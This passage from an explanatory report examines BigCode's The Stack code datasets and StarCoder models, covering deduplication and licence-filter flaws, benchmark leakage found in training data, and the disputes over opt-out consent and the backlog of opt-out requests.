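Near-deduplication removed 52% of v2's volume but only 13% of v3's. The bug probably explains part of the difference, though other changes, such as leaving out little-used forks, may also have contributed. Developers who trained on the near-deduplicated v2, or on datasets derived from it such as CraneCode, lost usable code because of the bug.

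### Outdated and wrongly licensed files

The files that remained in v2 also had problems. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, checked about 583 million of them against World of Code, a research database of the history of nearly all public repositories. Git, the system most programmers use to track changes, gives each version of a file a fingerprint based on its contents. The researchers used these fingerprints to find the same version wherever it occurred and see whether anyone had later changed it.

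In a random sample of 1 in 128 files, 17.3% had a newer version somewhere. About one in six of those had received a bug fix, judging by words such as "fix" or "error" in the commit message. Many of the updates were already old when BigCode built The Stack v2; their median date was June 2020.

Jahanshahi and Mockus then searched all 87 million files of a smaller, more heavily filtered version of v2 for known security flaws. They looked for later changes whose descriptions cited an entry in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and found such changes to 19,944 files. The descriptions cited 6,947 different vulnerabilities.

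These counts are approximate. When the researchers checked 20 supposed bug fixes by hand, three were not clearly fixes. They also treated every file changed in a security fix as vulnerable, though a fix can include changes to harmless files, and they missed any vulnerability that the programmer did not cite by its catalogue number. They did not test whether models trained on these files write less secure code.

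The audit also estimated how many files had slipped past the licence filter as copies in other projects, a weakness that v1 already had. Jahanshahi and Mockus looked up the earliest known appearance of each file that occurred in several projects. For 60.9 million files, this was in a different project from the one BigCode had recorded. They then compared the licences of the two projects:

| Licence according to The Stack v2 | Licence of the earliest known project | Files |
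|---|---|---|
| permissive | none found | 10.3 million |
| none found | permissive | 9.3 million |
| none found | restrictive | 1.9 million |
| permissive | restrictive | 1.0 million |

In the other 38.4 million cases, the two licences were the same kind. So about 2.9 million files, or 0.5% of those examined, seem to come from projects with restrictive licences, which BigCode meant to exclude. The smaller version of v2 has about 286,000 such files, or 0.3%.

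The true number could be higher or lower, because a file can carry a different licence from the project around it and the earliest copy in the database may not be the original. The audit also missed restrictively licensed files that someone had edited slightly after copying, because the fingerprints match only exact copies. The larger version of the data should have contained all of the smaller one, but the researchers found that the two lists overlapped by only 26%, and this discrepancy is unexplained.

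The audit means that companies such as Infosys, which chose v2 partly for its licence filter, still get some restrictively licensed code, though much less than they would without the filter. Version 3 detects licences in the same way, so it probably has the same weakness.

### BigCode's deduplication script and file histories

Developers have reused BigCode's tools as well as its data, sometimes for purposes the tools were not designed for. The Stack v2 contains one version of each repository, but some newer training sets include each project's whole history so that models can learn how programmers change code. In *Git History Is a Pangenome* (November 2026), Chopra, who works at the code-hosting company GitLab, tested what BigCode's published deduplication script does to such histories.

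The main test used a random sample of 306 active, permissively licensed repositories. The typical history contained 19 times as much text as the current code, because each change leaves most of a file as it was. Removing exact duplicates barely reduced the total, since every version differs slightly from the last. BigCode's script, run at the same similarity setting as v2, cut this to about twice the size of the current code.

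However, the script often kept an outdated version, because it keeps the first file in the input from each group of similar files, regardless of date. When Chopra supplied the versions in an effectively random order, the script kept the current version of only 52% of files, and only 40% in a set of large, long-running projects. Keeping the newest version in each group raised both figures to 94% and left only slightly more text. Developers can do this by sorting the files from newest to oldest before running the script.

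The Stack v2 itself does not have this problem, because building it never required choosing between versions of the same file. Chopra did not train any models, so the effect of outdated versions on a model's coding ability remains unknown.

Version histories also make it harder to keep test answers out of training data. In SWE-bench, a widely used test, models must repair real bugs in 12 Python projects whose maintainers have already published the fixes. Chopra traced 2,229 of these fixes and found that the corrected lines survived in a median of 18 later versions of the files. Deduplication removes many of these copies, but it keeps one file from each group of duplicates, and the newest file in a group usually contains the fix. Developers who train on version histories therefore need to search every remaining version for test answers.

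## How BigCode's openness and consent process have been judged

Jahanshahi and Mockus could audit The Stack v2 because BigCode had published its data. Most competing developers keep their data secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has fewer faults. Publication also let programmers see that BigCode had used their code, and some of them objected.

### Open weights, open data and open source

AI developers use the word "open" for quite different releases, which Lozhkov and colleagues separate by how much the developer publishes. OpenAI and Google sell access to GPT-4 and Gemini but release neither weights nor data. Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek release weights but not training data, so social scientists, for example, cannot examine it for bias. The StarCoder models are among the few released with their training data and software as well, along with the Allen Institute's OLMo and EleutherAI's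 Pythia.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates developers on how many of 100 kinds of information they disclose about their models. StarCoder scored 85 in the May 2024 edition, the highest of 14 developers' models, against an average of 58. The December 2025 edition, which did not cover BigCode, had an average of 40, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. The researchers had changed the criteria and some of the companies they rated, which may explain part of the fall. Training data, which BigCode had published, was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

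The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data, and to let anyone use the system for any purpose. The organisation judged that OLMo and Pythia met the definition and that StarCoder2 probably would if BigCode changed its licence, OpenRAIL-M, which restricts how the model can be used.

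The case for restrictions starts from the harm a code model can do, and Hughes and colleagues cite research on malware and insecure code as a reason for caution. OpenAI can cut off a customer who misuses its service, but a developer who has published weights cannot take them back. A licence at least gives that developer grounds to sue, and its restrictions also apply to customers of products built on the model.

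Open-source advocates reply that users are not free if a developer can decide which purposes are acceptable. The restrictions also probably influence cautious companies more than criminals. A malware author is already breaking the law and is unlikely to respect a licence, while an honest company has to work out what the terms mean and copy them into its contracts.

### Test questions in StarCoder's training data

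Public training data also lets researchers check whether a model was trained on test questions. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) searched StarCoder's training data for material from 83 software-engineering benchmarks in Python, Java and C/C++. They chose StarCoder partly because it was a capable model with public training data.

The search covered about 1.7 trillion pairs of texts. A MinHash program, similar to the one BigCode used for near-deduplication, flagged 6,643 pairs as possible copies. Eight people with at least four years of programming experience then checked these by hand, two to each pair. They counted a pair as a match if the texts were identical apart from formatting and comments, or if the code did the same thing with small changes such as renamed variables.

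On average, 4.8% of the items in the Python tests were in the training data, compared with 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C/C++. A few tests fared much worse:

| Test | What it measures | Items found in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | repairing small programs | 100% |
| BigCloneBench | recognising duplicated code | 55.7% |
| APPS | solving programming problems | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real projects | 10.6% |

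Some programmers had put whole benchmarks on GitHub, and some benchmarks drew on the same repositories as the training data. A 7-billion-parameter StarCoder model solved APPS problems that had leaked into its training data 4.9 times as often as the other APPS problems. Memorisation probably explains much of this gap, but widely copied problems may also be easier.

Zhou and colleagues released versions of all 83 tests without the leaked items. These are clean only for StarCoder, since a model with undisclosed training data may have been trained on other items. Developers of new datasets can also check them for overlap with The Stack. Razvan27, a Hugging Face user, published a code dataset that marks exact and near-duplicates of files in The Stack v1 and v2, so researchers can test models on files that are in neither.

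### Early reactions to the opt-out

Between January and March 2023, BigCode members asked programmers and researchers what they thought of the data collection. They interviewed people at organisations whose code was in The Stack and ran workshops at Open Data Day and the Mozilla Festival. The 50 participants came mainly from North America and Europe. Hughes and colleagues report that most felt neutral or positive about AI training on their permissively licensed code. All of them liked the "Am I in The Stack" tool, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out.

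This is weak evidence about programmers in general. The participants worked with open research and data or chose to attend events about them, and one of the organisations, the Alan Turing Institute, employed a co-author of the Governance Card. The 44 opt-outs before StarCoder's training are equally hard to interpret, because BigCode had opened the process less than three months before the cut-off for that version and had announced it on Twitter. Many programmers who would have objected had probably never heard of the dataset.

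Some of those who opted out wanted BigCode to ask permission first, and some thought it unfair to use their work without payment. Others worried that someone could trace a model's faulty output back to them and hold them legally liable. A few had left personal data in their code or thought it was too poor to train on.

### Code without a licence

BigCode defended opt-out partly by arguing that a permissive licence already shows a willingness to share. That argument does not cover no-licence code, which BigCode kept out of v1 but admitted to v2. Lozhkov and colleagues say they excluded commercially licensed code because its owners did not intend such use, and copyleft code because they were unsure how its developers felt about AI training and there was relatively little of it. They give no reason in that passage for admitting no-licence code, but it was probably quantity, since BigCode could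 not detect a licence for most repositories.

The choice is hard to defend on grounds of consent. BigCode excluded copyleft code, which its authors allow others to reuse on certain terms, but kept unlicensed code unless its authors objected, even though they had given no permission. Many of those authors may never have thought about licences and might not mind, but BigCode cannot tell which ones.

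The programmer scy objected after finding 91 of their repositories in the dataset, many without an open-source licence. A user who posted a complaint titled *Legal issue(s)* on the dataset's Hugging Face page argued that offering an opt-out is no defence against copyright infringement.

If training is fair use under US copyright law, developers need no licence for it. Two California judges found fair use for AI companies in June 2025, though one said that such copying will often be illegal, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026). In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI and left open whether training generative AI is fair use.

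A court ruling in favour of training would not necessarily protect someone who publishes the files. BigCode released The Stack v2 as a list of identifiers, and downloading the files in bulk requires an agreement with Software Heritage and the French research institute Inria. According to Hugging Face, The Stack v3 contains the files themselves, including code with no licence. Hugging Face is therefore redistributing code that its authors have not licensed to anyone.

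### Software Heritage's principles

Software Heritage, whose archive supplied the code for v2, set conditions for training models on it. Developers must release the models under a suitable open licence, along with the documentation and tools needed to use them. They must also identify the initial training data precisely, for example by publishing the archive's identifiers. Where possible, authors should be able to exclude their code before training begins. Hugging Face's *Terms of Use for The Stack v2* extend these principles to everyone who trains a model on the dataset, so companies are formally barred from using v2 to build closed models.

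Software Heritage described StarCoder2 as the first model aligned with its principles. Eure, a contributor to the free-software project Guix, disputed this in May 2024. Eure objected that the training data included code with no licence and that StarChat2, Hugging Face's demonstration assistant, produced code without attribution or licence information.

However, the principles do not exclude code without a licence. They rely on published identifiers to make credit possible, and BigCode published them. The condition on excluding code before training was a bigger problem, because BigCode had fallen behind on opt-out requests.

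### The backlog of requests

At first BigCode kept roughly to its plan of an update every three months. Version 1.1 removed code whose owners had opted out by 15 November 2022, and v1.2 covered requests up to 9 February 2023. Version 1.3 did not appear until 2026, though the plan would have produced about 13 updates between the two versions. It also removed repositories whose owners are no longer on GitHub.

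Hughes and colleagues wrote that if BigCode could no longer maintain the dataset, it planned to stop distributing it in that form and tighten the terms of use. Instead, v1.2 stayed online for more than three years. In August 2026, users were still downloading the v1 dataset about 24,000 times a month.

Opt-out requests for v2 also remained open. In a post from about March 2024, scy reported that 99.8% of the opt-out requests on GitHub were still open, some of them a year old. BigCode may have removed some code without closing the request, so an open request does not prove that the code was still in the dataset. But in *Legal issue(s)*, a separate complaint with the same title, the programmer arborelia reported that BigCode had removed arborelia's code from v2.1, according to the "Am I in The Stack" tool, while v2.0.1 still contained it. BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on v2.0.1, and Hugging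 Face was still distributing that version.

Lozhkov and colleagues report that they handled opt-outs when preparing StarCoder2's data, so they probably applied only the earlier requests. By May 2024, according to Eure, Hugging Face had begun to honour more opt-out requests but was still far behind. In *Opt-out form*, a discussion on the dataset's page, one participant later counted more than 1,700 requests and found that the earliest still seemed to be pending.

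### What removal cannot undo

Removing code quickly would still not have affected copies in other repositories or models already trained on it. Hughes and colleagues described removing specific information from trained weights as an open technical challenge.

An opt-out can therefore protect code only from future training, and only if developers use an up-to-date version of the data. The v2 terms keep v1's rule that users must switch to the newest usable version. Hugging Face's v3 cards include a promise to remove opted-out code before each patch release, but they do not repeat that rule.

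Derived datasets weaken the opt-out protection further. StarCoderData, which Engineering Group was still using in 2026, reflects only opt-out requests made by February 2023. Unless the company applied later requests itself, it trained its model on code whose owners had since opted out.

Owners who leave their code in the dataset may still lose the credit that their licences require. An anonymous complainant argued in *Legal issue(s)* that BigCode could not copy code without the required notices and then leave users to restore them. BigCode answers that users can trace each file to its repository, and v3 also lists the licences detected for each file. This helps developers who work with the dataset, but not people who use an assistant trained on it.

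### Opt-out and consent

In *Opt-out form*, the programmer ghisvail argued that BigCode should have asked permission before using anyone's code. Replying for Hugging Face, clem called The Stack a "practical middle ground", large enough to train good models but more transparent and consensual than training in secret. ghisvail called this a false dichotomy, because BigCode could have asked for permission. clem welcomed the idea of an opt-in dataset and asked for someone to lead it.

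Another participant thought The Stack was far better than common practice but hesitated to call it consensual. Like BigCode, this participant noted that many licences predate code models, citing the roughly 20-year-old Apache 2.0. The participant suggested that Hugging Face help design new licences.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?*, surveyed 32 practitioners, including six who had asked BigCode to remove their code. Those six stressed that ethical sourcing requires opt-in consent. Most of the 32 thought that existing code models met the researchers' definition of ethical sourcing only partly or not at all, and they named transparency and opt-in consent as areas for improvement. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, and the six had already objected to BigCode's use of their code.

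Requiring opt-in consent could also make models less accurate, and most of the survey's respondents would accept a loss of no more than 10% for the sake of ethical sourcing. Xu and colleagues note that individual consent is impractical for datasets collected from sites such as GitHub. An opt-in dataset would almost certainly be much smaller than The Stack. In BigCode's early experiments, even filtering for permissive licences lowered a small model's test score.

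### The NixOS dispute

The release of v3 revived the argument in July 2026. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor to the Linux distribution NixOS asked NixOS to withdraw its repositories. The contributor could not do this alone because BigCode had given the choice to repository owners, so volunteers have no separate right to remove code they wrote for a shared project.

Another contributor asked why anyone who objected to AI training would work on a project under the MIT licence, which permits use "without restriction". In this view, programmers should express their wishes when they choose a licence and accept that people they dislike may benefit from their work. The first contributor replied that the MIT licence still requires copies to include the copyright notice. The contributor argued that The Stack leaves users to match files with their notices, and that training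 then discards that information.

A third participant noted that the MIT licence's notice condition applies only to complete copies and "substantial portions", and doubted that a model would often reproduce enough code to count. The licence clearly permits a great deal of reuse, but it does not settle whether a dataset or a model has met that condition.

Some contributors had practical reasons for not opting out. One welcomed training on NixOS code because it would make models better at helping NixOS users. Another thought it was too late to withdraw because commercial models had surely been trained on the code already.

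A participant put the request on the agenda of the project's seven-member Steering Committee. *Steering Committee Report*, which a member published on luj.fr on 9 August 2026, does not mention a decision. It describes a divided committee that can take days or weeks to find the four votes it needs on any subject.

### Adoption by other developers

Hugging Face is the clearest adopter of BigCode's opt-out process. It kept the "Am I in The Stack" tool for v3, applied existing requests before the release, and continues to accept new ones. The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice, presents BigCode's data governance as a case study.

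BigCode's data has spread further than its consent process. Infosys and Engineering Group trained on existing versions of the data, so they benefited from removals BigCode had already made. Meta and DeepSeek kept their training data secret and did not offer even the first step in BigCode's process, which lets programmers check whether the data includes their work.

The Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text for training language models, has a stricter licence rule than BigCode's. It reuses The Stack v2 but keeps only code from openly licensed repositories, as Common Pile's *Stack V2* explains. If a repository has several licences, all of them must be on a list of approved permissive licences. This rule excludes code with no licence whether or not its owners object, but it relies on BigCode's licence detection and so can repeat its mistakes.
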